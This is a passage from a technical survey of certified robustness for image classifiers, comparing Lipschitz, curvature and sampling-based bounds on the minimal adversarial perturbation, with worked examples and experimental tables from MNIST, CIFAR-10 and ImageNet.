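It never changes, so the true slope is 0 and no perturbation can alter the decision. In the formula, β_11 = β_22 = 1 and β_12 = β_21 = −1. Suppose the input to both units is 0. For R = 1 the slopes lie between 0.269 and 0.731, and the bound is

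√(2 · 0.731² − 2 · 0.269²) ≈ 0.96.

The positive terms contain the slope 0.731 and the negative terms the slope 0.269, although all four terms describe the same two units at the same point. Both units receive the same input, so their slopes are always equal and the four terms always sum to zero. The formula loses this information because it bounds each term separately.

| R | Highest slope | Lowest slope | Slope bound | Margin divided by bound | Certified radius |
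|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1.03 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The best certified radius is about 1.03, although the true radius is infinite. The error also appears at small R, where the bound is close to √R, so at R = 0.01 the bound is already 0.1.

For comparison, Hein and Andriushchenko apply the product of layer norms to the margin of the same kind of network. This gives the global bound ‖a‖_2 · ‖U‖_{2,2}, where a is the vector of output-weight differences and ‖U‖_{2,2} is the spectral norm of the input-weight matrix. In the example both factors are √2, so the global bound is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5, about half the radius from the local bound.

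Zhang and colleagues recover part of the lost cancellation by bounding each entry of the gradient instead of each pair of units, choosing the higher or lower slope by the sign of the weight product. In the example, the first entry is the difference of two slopes and the second is zero. For R = 1, the first entry lies between −0.46 and 0.46, so the slope bound falls from 0.96 to 0.46. After optimising over R, the certified radius rises to 1.54.

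Bounding by entries is not always better, however. Suppose the input weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both output differences are 1, and the ball is so large that the slopes can take any value between 0 and 1. The two weight vectors are orthogonal, so no pair of different units contributes to the sum, and the pairwise bound is 2, which is exact. The entries of the gradient are at most 2 and 1 in absolute value, so bounding by entries gives √5, about 2.24. This bound is loose because the first entry reaches 2 only when both slopes are 1, which makes the second entry zero.

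### Gaussian kernels

The scores of a kernel classifier are weighted sums over its stored training examples x_1, …, x_n:

f_j(x) = Σ_r v_jr k(x_r, x), with k(x_r, x) = e^(−γ‖x_r − x‖²) for the Gaussian kernel.

The number γ sets how fast the similarity fades with distance, and training determines the coefficients v_jr. Support vector machines are the best-known classifiers of this form. The squared gradient of a margin is again a double sum, now over pairs of training examples. With b_r = v_cr − v_jr, the term for the pair (r, s) is

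4γ² b_r b_s ⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ e^(−γ(‖y − x_r‖² + ‖y − x_s‖²)).

Lemma 2.1 gives closed-form maximum and minimum values over the ball for both the inner product and the exponential factor. Proposition 2.1 combines these values according to the sign of b_r b_s and sums the results.

Hein and Andriushchenko call this bound "not very tight" and attribute this to bounding each term separately, which ignores cancellation between terms, as it does for the network. The lemma also loosens the bound within each term, because it maximizes the inner product and the exponential factor separately. Both factors depend on y only through its distance from the midpoint of x_r and x_s. As this distance grows, the inner product rises and the exponential factor falls, so they reach their maxima on opposite sides of the ball, and no single point attains the product of the maxima.

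This second loss alone can be substantial. For one training example with b = 1 and γ = 1, the gradient norm at distance t from the example is 2t·e^(−t²), which is at most 0.86. If the input is at distance 1 from the example and R = 0.5, the proposition combines the factor t = 1.5 from the far side of the ball with the exponential for t = 0.5 from the near side, which gives a bound of 2.34. Maximising each term over the single variable t would remove this loss with little extra computation, but cancellation between terms would still be lost.

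In the experiments on MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko compared the average certified ℓ2 radius with the average size of the adversarial perturbations that they found:

| Training | Test error | Average certified radius | Average adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| Standard kernel regularisation | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 |
| Their gradient penalty | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 |

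The perturbations are 33 to 69 times larger than the certified radii. The two measures also rank the classifiers differently, because the classifier with the largest certified radius had the smallest perturbation. The minimal distance lies between the two columns, so the certificates are too weak to show which classifier is more robust. They also took a lot of computation, since the formula sums over all 3.6 billion ordered pairs of the 60,000 training images for each input, rival class and radius. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore evaluated the guarantee only for the best parameter setting of each method.

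A global bound for kernel classifiers avoids the repeated sums. Every kernel has an associated function space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with its own norm. The Lipschitz constant of a function in this space is at most its RKHS norm times a constant that depends only on the kernel. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, derive exact formulas for this constant for a broad family of kernels. For the Gaussian kernel it is √(2γ), which they describe as well known. Computing the bound for f_c − f_j takes one double sum per pair of classes. In the example with a single training point, the RKHS norm is 1, so the global bound is √2, or 1.41. This is well below the 2.34 from the local formula, even though it holds over the whole space. The 2017 experiments do not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much the global bound would have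 helped on MNIST.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, tested a version of the RKHS bound on 100 randomly generated Gaussian-kernel classifiers built from MNIST images and found that it could be loose. Some of that looseness may be avoidable. For a kernel e^(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) of width σ, they use the constant max(1/σ, 1), but the exact value is 1/σ, which is smaller when σ exceeds 1. Their method approximates the Lipschitz constant more closely from gradients at sampled points. Its accuracy holds only with high probability, so a radius derived from it lacks the certainty of Theorem 2.1.

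### How much the local bound gained

Hein and Andriushchenko measured the benefit of the local bound on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units. They trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without regularisation, with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), with weight decay (penalising large weights), and with their own penalty on the gradients of the margins. For each test image they computed the certified radius twice, once with the global bound ‖a‖_2 · ‖U‖_{2,2} and once with Proposition 2.2 and the search over R. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one.

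| Data | None | Dropout | Weight decay | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A ratio of 0.13 means the local radius is nearly eight times the global one, and a ratio of 0.69 means it is about 1.4 times as large. The local bound's advantage was modest for two of the four MNIST networks and large for all the CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the advantage was greatest under the gradient penalty, plausibly because that penalty flattens the margins at the training points without limiting their slope elsewhere.

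This gain comes partly from restricting the bound to a ball and partly from Proposition 2.2 accounting for which units reinforce each other, which the product of norms ignores. In the two-unit example, the pairwise bound rises to √2 as R goes to infinity and certifies a radius of 0.71, compared with 0.5 from the product of norms. Restricting the bound to a ball then raises the radius from 0.71 to 1.03. The ratios in the table combine both improvements, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

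The pairwise bound is also not always smaller than the product of norms. In one example, three units have input weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, and all output differences equal 1. For very large R, the highest slopes approach 1 and the lowest approach 0, so the pairwise bound approaches the square root of the sum of the positive β_rm, which is √5, or about 2.24. The product of norms is √4.5, or about 2.12. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the smaller. This would have made little difference in the experiments, because Hein and Andriushchenko report that the global guarantee was worse for all regularisers and datasets.

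Hein and Andriushchenko conclude from these results that global constants will "obviously" be too coarse for deep networks. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from shallow networks that had not been trained to have a small global constant.

### Why the method stopped at one hidden layer

In principle the same expansion works for deeper networks. The gradient becomes a sum over paths, each of which runs from the class score through one unit in every hidden layer. A path contributes the product of the weights along it, multiplied by the slopes of its units. Every additional layer multiplies the number of paths by its width, and the squared norm involves pairs of paths:

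| Hidden layers of 1,024 units | Paths | Ordered pairs of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 1.2 quintillion |

At a single point y, all the slopes are known, so multiplying the layers' matrices together sums over all these paths without listing them. Over a ball, the slopes are known only as ranges, and the choice between the higher and the lower slope depends on the sign of a term that involves every weight along both paths. Hein and Andriushchenko write that one therefore has to consider almost every path separately, and that the amount of computation grows rapidly.

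One can avoid enumerating every path by keeping two totals for each unit, one for paths with a positive weight product and one for paths with a negative product. Ordinary matrix multiplication carries both totals from layer to layer. The bound still ignores cancellation between terms, though, and each additional layer creates more terms that would have cancelled. A deeper network also needs a new method for bounding the slopes. In the first hidden layer, the input to a unit is linear in x, so its range over the ball can be computed exactly. From the second layer on, the input depends on the outputs of earlier units, so its range has to be bounded as well. Weng and colleagues also describe a closed-form bound as hard to derive for more than one hidden layer.

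Methods that preserve more of the cancellation also require more computation as depth increases. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, treat the slopes as unknowns between 0 and 1 and write the gradient norm as the maximum of a polynomial in them. They use the same unknown for a slope wherever it appears. In the two-unit example the maximum is 1, which is lower than the 1.41 and 2 of the two global bounds above. It is still not 0 because the slopes of the two identical units remain separate unknowns.

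The degree of the polynomial equals the number of weight layers, so it is two for one hidden layer and three for two. Latorre and colleagues bound its maximum with linear programs. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the basic version of their program has about 1.5 million variables at degree two and 930 million at degree three, not counting the units a second hidden layer would add. They reduce these numbers considerably by exploiting missing connections between units, as in convolutional networks, where each unit connects to only a small patch of the previous layer.

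Hein and Andriushchenko also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, but for these they could report only the sizes of the adversarial perturbations they found. They named tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

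## How linear approximation is used, and when it yields a guarantee

The adversarial perturbations that Hein and Andriushchenko compare with their certificates come from a linear approximation. Linearisation replaces each score near x by its value at x plus its gradient times the displacement:

f_j(x + δ) ≈ f_j(x) + ⟨∇f_j(x), δ⟩.

This approximation makes it easy to find a nearby input that changes the decision, and any such input gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. A certificate, however, requires a bound on the remainder, the error of the approximation.

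### A convex problem with pixel limits

Let g = f_c − f_j be the margin over a rival class j, and let v be its gradient at x. After linearisation, the search for the smallest perturbation that lets class j catch up becomes

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to ⟨v, δ⟩ ≤ −g(x) and 0 ≤ x_r + δ_r ≤ 1 for every pixel r.

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Hein and Andriushchenko solve the problem once for each rival class and keep the shortest perturbation. For a linear classifier, its length is the exact minimal adversarial distance among valid images.

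For the ℓ2 norm, the solution moves every pixel against the gradient, δ_r = −λv_r, and stops a pixel when it reaches 0 or 1. Only λ is unknown. As λ grows, the linearised margin falls and more pixels reach their limits. The value of λ at which a pixel stops can be computed in advance as the distance from the pixel's original value to its limit, divided by |v_r|. The algorithm sorts these values, finds the two neighbouring ones between which the linearised margin reaches zero, and solves a linear equation for λ there. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time is O(d log d) for d pixels.

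Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5), a margin of 0.5 and the gradient (−1, −1). The coordinates of δ must then sum to 0.5. Without pixel limits, the smallest δ is (0.25, 0.25), with norm 0.35, but it would raise the first pixel to 1.15. With the limits, the first pixel reaches 1 at λ = 0.1, when the coordinates of δ sum to only 0.2. Only the second pixel can change after that, so the solution is (0.1, 0.4), with norm 0.41.

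Hein and Andriushchenko write that the main attacks of the time enforced the limits by clipping the finished result. Clipping (0.25, 0.25) gives (0.1, 0.25), which is a valid image but leaves a linearised margin of 0.15. Their algorithm accounts for the clipping when it chooses the step length. It also detects when the linearised problem has no solution, which happens here for any margin above 0.6.

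The algorithms for the other two norms take the same time. For ℓ1, the algorithm moves pixels to their limits one at a time, in decreasing order of |v_r|, until the margin reaches zero. For ℓ∞, it moves all pixels by the same amount, except those that reach a limit first. In the example, the minimal ℓ1 norm is 0.5 and the minimal ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. The printed ℓ∞ algorithm reverses the two directions of movement, but the proof has them right.

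### Placing the point on the decision boundary

A real classifier's margin differs from its linear approximation, so the computed perturbation may fall short of the decision boundary or overshoot it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore run a binary search over the required drop in the margin instead of fixing it at g(x). For each trial value, they solve the linearised problem and evaluate the real classifier at the resulting image. If the decision has changed, they try a smaller drop, and otherwise a larger one.

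The example used with the proof of Theorem 2.1 has the margin g(y) = 1 − y² at y = 0.5. Ignoring pixel limits, the linear model puts the boundary 0.75 away. The binary search shortens this to the true distance, 0.5.

In more than one dimension, the perturbation can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. The margin g(y) = 1 − y_1 − 3y_2² has the gradient (−1, 0) at the origin, so every trial moves along the first axis, and the search ends at a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is only 0.55 away, mostly along the second axis. The distance of 1 is still a valid upper bound, but it is nearly twice the true distance.

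This matters when one uses the upper bound to judge a certificate, because a large gap between the two may be partly due to the attack. For their networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko describe the two bounds as "not too far away" from each other, which limits how loose either can be. The gap was far larger for the kernel classifiers. The comparison alone doesn't show which bound accounts for that gap, but the certificate is the more likely cause because its slope bound is known to be loose.

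### Why the linearised distance guarantees nothing

The linearised distance, g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q, takes much less computation than the bound in Theorem 2.1, but it does not guarantee robustness at x. It is the theorem's quotient for a ball of radius zero, without the cap that makes the theorem true. For g(y) = 1 − y² at y = 0.5, it equals 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the actual distance to the decision boundary. For the earlier margin 1 − 100y² at y = 0, it is infinite because the gradient is zero.

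The linearised distance is a valid certified radius when the margin is convex, because a convex margin never falls below its tangent. For example, the margin e^(−y) has a linearised distance of 1 at y = 0, which is a better certificate than the 0.567 from Theorem 2.1. A concave margin such as 1 − y² never rises above its tangent, so its linearised distance is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Neural network margins are in general neither convex nor concave.

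### Adding a bound on the remainder

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turn the linearisation into a certificate by subtracting its largest possible error. They work with a loss ℓ whose value shows whether the classifier is right. Their choice is ℓ(x) = max_{i≠c} f_i(x) − f_c(x), where c is the correct class. For a correctly classified input this is the margin with its sign reversed, and an error requires ℓ to reach ℓ0 = 0. The largest error of the linearisation for perturbations of size up to ε is

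ω(ε) = sup_{x, ‖v‖≤ε} { ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ⟨v, ∇ℓ(x)⟩ }.

Only errors in the harmful direction count, those where the true loss is above the linear prediction. For any perturbation v of size at most ε, the definition and Hölder's inequality give

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖v‖ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε),

with the dual norm for the gradient. If v causes an error, the left-hand side is at least ℓ0, and therefore

‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ0 − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖.

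This holds only for perturbations of size at most ε, since ω(ε) covers no others. But if the right-hand side is itself at least ε, no perturbation shorter than ε can cause an error. The condition for certifying ε is thus

(ℓ0 − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε.

Finlay and Oberman call it the ω-bound. The size ε has the same role as R in Theorem 2.1. The left-hand side never increases as ε grows, so a binary search can find the largest ε that satisfies the condition.

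In the running example, ℓ(y) = y² − 1, so ℓ(0.5) = −0.75 and the gradient is 1. The remainder is (y + v)² − y² − 2yv = v² at every point, so ω(ε) = ε². The condition becomes 0.75 − ε² ≥ ε, and its largest solution is ε = 0.5, the true distance, whereas Theorem 2.1 gave 0.411. The ω-bound is exact here because the perturbation that increases the linear term most also has the largest remainder.

Two features of the definition can make the bound loose. First, the supremum is taken over all inputs, so one sharp transition anywhere increases the ω used at every input. Hein and Andriushchenko made the same objection to global Lipschitz constants. A local version would be just as valid, because the derivation requires only the remainder at the given input. Second, the loss has a kink wherever the runner-up class changes, so ω can be positive even for a linear classifier with three classes. Applying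 the condition to each rival's margin separately avoids this.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can compute ω exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by measuring the remainder at sampled images and perturbations and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest values. They therefore call the published figures a heuristic measure, and they acknowledge that the bound fails on some test images. They also incorrectly describe the comparison as "rigorous certification" in the same paper.

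Their own results show that the estimated ω-bound can fail. They list the share of images for which the bound does not rule out an error and the share that attacks actually fooled. If the bound were valid, the first share could not be smaller than the second on the same images, but it is smaller in three of sixteen comparisons. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, the estimated bound did not rule out errors on 19.4% of images, while attacks succeeded on 24.9%.

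### Curvature as a proved bound on the remainder

For smooth networks one can bound the remainder through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If its norm never exceeds K, Taylor's theorem limits the remainder to K‖δ‖²/2. With b = ‖∇g(x)‖_q for the slope at the input, the margin after a perturbation is at least

g(x) − b‖δ‖ − K‖δ‖²/2.

This stays non-negative up to the radius

r = (−b + √(b² + 2K·g(x))) / K.

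The certified radius is the smallest r over all rivals. If K holds only within a ball of radius R, the certified radius must again be capped at R. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the theorem in this form, but prints the p-norm of the gradient where the proof uses the dual norm. The two norms agree for ℓ2, the only case the paper tests, but for ℓ∞ the printed version can certify too large a radius. For example, if the margin is nearly linear, with value 2 and gradient (3, 4), the printed version gives a radius of about 0.5 instead of 0.286.

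The next table applies the formula, with the largest curvature anywhere as K, to margins from earlier examples.

| Margin and input | True distance | Linearised distance | Theorem 2.1 | Curvature formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y² at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 − 100y² at 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| tanh(y) at 1 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| tanh(10y) at 1 | 1 | 12 million | 0.83 | 0.16 |

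The formula is exact in the first two rows, where the curvature is constant. In the last row, the sharp transition near y = 0 determines K, so the radius is very small even though the margin is almost flat at the input. A global curvature bound has the same weakness as a global Lipschitz constant, which certifies a radius of 0.10 in that row.

When the curvature formula certifies a larger radius, it does so because it uses the exact gradient at x. In the earlier network with two hidden units that cancel, this gradient is exactly zero, and only the curvature bound does not account for the cancellation. With K = 1/4, the formula certifies a radius of 2.83, while Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise slope bound certifies 1.03.

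A certificate that omits the gradient gives no guarantee, just like one that omits the remainder. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published certificate that relied on the flatness of the loss, a property of its curvature, and omitted the first-order term. For a tolerated rise in loss of 0.0001, that certificate gives a radius of 0.0299 in the network's internal feature space. But a perturbation of length 0.01, which is within that radius, raises the loss by 0.00232, about 23 times the tolerance.

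Weng and colleagues estimate K from the Hessian at sampled points. They do not prove a value for it either, so their radii are estimates. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the curvature-based estimate was larger than the slope-based one for 82% of the images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random.

### Singla and Feizi's certificates

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, supplied the missing proof, with curvature bounds for whole networks. They also make better use of such a bound than the formula above, because they work with the actual margin instead of a quadratic approximation to it. For a number η, let

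D(η) = min_y { ½‖y − x‖² + η·g(y) }, using the ℓ2 norm.

The function g(y) is 0 at every point y on the boundary, so the expression in braces equals half the squared distance from x to y there. The minimum over all y cannot exceed this value at any boundary point, so every positive D(η) certifies the radius √(2D(η)).

The margin is not convex, so a search could stop at a local minimum, which would make D(η) too large and the certificate false. The curvature bound prevents this. The Hessian of the expression in braces is I + η∇²g. If the eigenvalues of ∇²g lie between m < 0 and M > 0, this matrix has no negative eigenvalue when −1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m. For those η the expression is convex, and gradient steps lead to the true minimum. Singla and Feizi find the best η by bisection.

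Sometimes the minimising point lies on the decision boundary. This proves that no boundary point is closer to x, so the minimising point's distance from x is exactly the distance to the boundary. For 1 − y² at y = 0.5, the minimiser is y = 0.5/(1 − 2η). Setting η = 1/4, which is within the permitted range, puts it at y = 1, on the boundary.

Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to the minimising point. When that point is not on the boundary, the distance is still a valid radius, but it omits the term η·g(y). If the gradient of the margin is zero at x, the minimising point is x itself and the distance is 0, although √(2D(η)) can be well above 0.

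For one hidden layer, the bounds on the eigenvalues follow from

∇²g(y) = Σ_r a_r σ″(⟨u_r, y⟩) u_r u_rᵀ,

with the input weights u_r and output-weight differences a_r as before. Only σ″ depends on y. Replacing it by its largest or smallest possible value, according to the sign of a_r, gives two fixed matrices that enclose the Hessian at every input. For the softplus with sharpness κ, σ″ lies between 0 and κ/4, so the bound grows without limit as the softplus approaches the ReLU.

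For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi multiply norms layer by layer, which again makes the bound loose. They compared the proved bound with the largest curvature they observed at test images, on MNIST networks with sigmoid units and no curvature penalty. The bound was 10 times the observed value with two weight layers, about 170 times with three and about 3,900 times with four. Higher curvature between the test images may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain factors of this size.

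The remedy was to add the bound itself to the training loss. The table gives average ℓ2 radii for 150 correctly classified MNIST images, next to those from CROWN, which bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions.

| Weight layers | No penalty: curvature | No penalty: CROWN | With penalty: curvature | With penalty: CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
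| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

With the penalty, the curvature certificate gives radii more than twice as large as CROWN's, and test accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Without it, the certificate is worse than CROWN for networks deeper than two layers. A stronger penalty made the certificate exact for 44%, 23% and 20% of the test images on networks with two, three and four layers, respectively, compared with at most 2% without a penalty.

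Singla and Feizi certified 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 when they combined the penalty with training on worst-case perturbations. The competing certified training methods stayed just below 45%. But Singla and Feizi computed these figures with only the runner-up class as the target, so they do not rule out a switch to a third class, as in the earlier example where ship limited the radius instead of dog. The average radii for random targets were larger, which suggests that the runner-up is usually the nearest rival but does not prove it for any particular image.

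The method also requires smooth activation functions and the ℓ2 norm, and the experiments used only fully connected networks with two to four weight layers. A ReLU network has no useful Hessian bound because the linear approximation is exact inside each linear region and its error arises only when the input crosses into another region. Singla and Feizi offer a substitute only for two-layer networks. On CIFAR-10, where small fully connected networks perform badly, at most 26.5% of the images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5.

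Restricting the curvature bound to a ball around the input helped much less than restricting the slope bound had helped Hein and Andriushchenko. On two-layer networks trained without the penalty, the average radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, a simple local version of the bound brought no significant improvement.

### Curvature bounds for larger networks

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks and to any ℓp norm. They go back to the closed formula for r, which needs no iterative search, and improve the bound on K. Their rule covers a function h made of an inner part u and an outer part w, so that h(x) = w(u(x)). In the ℓ2 case it reads

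K_h ≤ L_w·K_u + K_w·L_u²,

where L is a Lipschitz constant and K the Lipschitz constant of the derivative. The first term covers the change in the derivative of u, passed on by w. The second covers the change in the derivative of w as its own input moves. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is simply the sum of the layers' curvature constants, so depth no longer multiplies the error.

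Entesari and colleagues also derive a condition for the curvature radius to be at least as large as the Lipschitz radius g/L. For a single rival class, the condition simplifies to K ≤ 2L(L − b)/g. The curvature certificate is therefore most useful where the slope at the input, b, is far below the worst slope, L.

A further refinement replaces ordinary Lipschitz constants with "anchored" ones, which compare the input with every other point rather than comparing all pairs of points. A certificate needs only these comparisons. For tanh(y) at y = 2, the anchored constant is 0.58 instead of 1, so the radius from the slope alone rises from 0.96 to 1.66, with no cap at R, compared with a true distance of 2.

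An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared networks trained with a curvature penalty against two Lipschitz-based methods. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy, each at a different ℓ2 radius.

| Network and training | Accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Lipschitz-based training | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
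| Layers with Lipschitz constant 1 | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| The same with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty raised certified accuracy at every radius, though in the last row it lowered ordinary accuracy by four points. The comparison changes both the training and the certificate, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the certificate alone.

The same curvature bound can also prove that a linearised attack will succeed. A step of length s straight against the gradient leaves a margin of at most g(x) − bs + Ks²/2, and if b² ≥ 2K·g(x), some s makes this bound zero. On a CIFAR-10 network with 56.2% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of the images at radius 0.14 and proved that attacks of that size exist for another 6.5%, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.7%. The attack certificates added little, because an ordinary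 gradient attack had already lowered this upper bound to 48.5%, and each adversarial example it finds is itself a proof. The gap of 1.3 percentage points between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack is much more notable, and it depends on having trained the network for a small curvature bound.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds the Hessian at the input to the expansion, so the remainder depends on how fast the Hessian can change. If T bounds that rate, the remainder is at most T‖δ‖³/6, which is far smaller than K‖δ‖²/2 for short perturbations. The paper gives what it describes as the first tractable method for computing T for smooth fully connected networks, again by composing bounds layer by layer.

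## Estimating the local constant of deep networks by sampling

Hein and Andriushchenko's closed formula does not extend beyond one hidden layer, but backpropagation can compute the gradient of a margin at any single point in a network of any depth. Weng and colleagues, in the same work that extended the theorem to ReLU networks, used such gradients to estimate the steepest slope in the ball. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses the 2017 formula min{g(x)/L, R} with a statistical estimate in place of L. This made the calculation feasible for ImageNet networks, but the resulting radius is no longer guaranteed.

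### From sampled gradients to a score

The simplest estimate of L is the largest gradient norm among randomly chosen points. It can never exceed the true maximum, so it makes the slope too small and the radius too large, which is the unsafe direction. CLEVER tries to correct for this by estimating how far the true maximum lies above the samples. For an input x, a rival class j and a radius R, the algorithm runs as follows:

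1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball B_p(x, R).
2. Compute ‖∇g‖_q at each point, where g = f_c − f_j, and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its right end-point â as the estimate of L.
5. Return min{g(x)/â, R}.

The batch numbers come from the original experiments, which all used R = 5. For an attack that may aim at any wrong class, the score is the smallest value over all those classes.

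On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, so 500 batches take between 24 and 74 minutes for each rival class of each image. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores. But each ImageNet image has 999 rival classes, and they computed scores over all rivals only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

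Extreme value theory does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. The average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution behind the draws. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of many draws. If its distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limit at all, that limit belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel and Fréchet families have no upper end. The reverse Weibull family ends at a finite value a:

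G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here G(y) is the probability that the maximum is at most y, b sets the spread and k sets the shape. Gradient norms in the ball cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper endpoint and used that endpoint as their estimate of the constant.

The margin g(y) = 1 − y² at y = 0.5 shows the idea at work. For R = 0.4, the slope 2|y| at a random point is equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 1.8. The probability that all n samples in a batch stay below some value s is

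(1 − (1.8 − s)/1.6)^n ≈ exp(−n(1.8 − s)/1.6),

which is a reverse Weibull distribution with end-point 1.8 and k = 1. A batch of 1,024 samples falls short of 1.8 by only 0.0016 on average, and the fit recovers most of that.

The theorem does not guarantee this outcome in general. The maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to the Gumbel family if values near its upper end are rare enough. For a ReLU network there may be no useful limit at all, since the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer. If the steepest linear region fills a billionth of the ball, 512,000 samples have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the sampled maxima are the same as if the region did not exist.

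Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted curve. The test did not reject the curve for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and target. This is weak evidence for the end-point, which lies beyond the observed maxima. The test was also less likely to reject the curve because they had fitted it to the same maxima.

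High dimension makes the extrapolation much harder. An example is the margin 1 − y_1² as a function of 150,528 inputs, of which only the first matters, with y_1 = 0.5 and R = 5. The slope is 1 at the input and reaches 11 at the edge of the ball, where y_1 = 5.5. But random points in a high-dimensional ball are typically displaced very little along any one axis, here by 5/√150,530, or 0.013. The largest upward displacement among 512,000 samples is about 0.06, so the steepest sampled slope is about 1.12. Dividing the margin of 0.75 by this slope gives a score of 0.67, although the true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The score would be safe only if the fitted end-point were at least 1.5, which is at least four times as far above the slope at the input as the steepest sample. Weng and colleagues suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing, but here the score would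 appear stable while it was still far too high.

### How the score compared with attacks

The experiments covered four networks for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues used 100 test images, skipped those the network misclassified, and chose three target classes for each image. The table compares the average ℓ2 score with the average length of the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong optimisation-based method. The last column gives the share of images for which the score was larger than the length of the attack's perturbation.

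| Network | Target class | Attack | Score | Score above attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | least likely | 0.767 | 0.357 | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | runner-up | 0.212 | 0.134 | 1% |
| MobileNet | least likely | 0.837 | 0.617 | 4% |
| MobileNet | random | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| MobileNet | runner-up | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | least likely | 0.628 | 0.524 | 25% |
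| Inception-v3 | random | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| Inception-v3 | runner-up | 0.287 | 0.234 | 15% |

In every case in the last column, the score is wrong for that image, because a successful perturbation is shorter than the supposedly safe distance. The true number of failures may be higher, since a better attack could find shorter perturbations. Weng and colleagues point out that on Inception-v3 the score usually exceeded the perturbation's length by only a small amount. That matters if the score is used as a rough measure of robustness, but a certificate has to hold for the particular image it covers.

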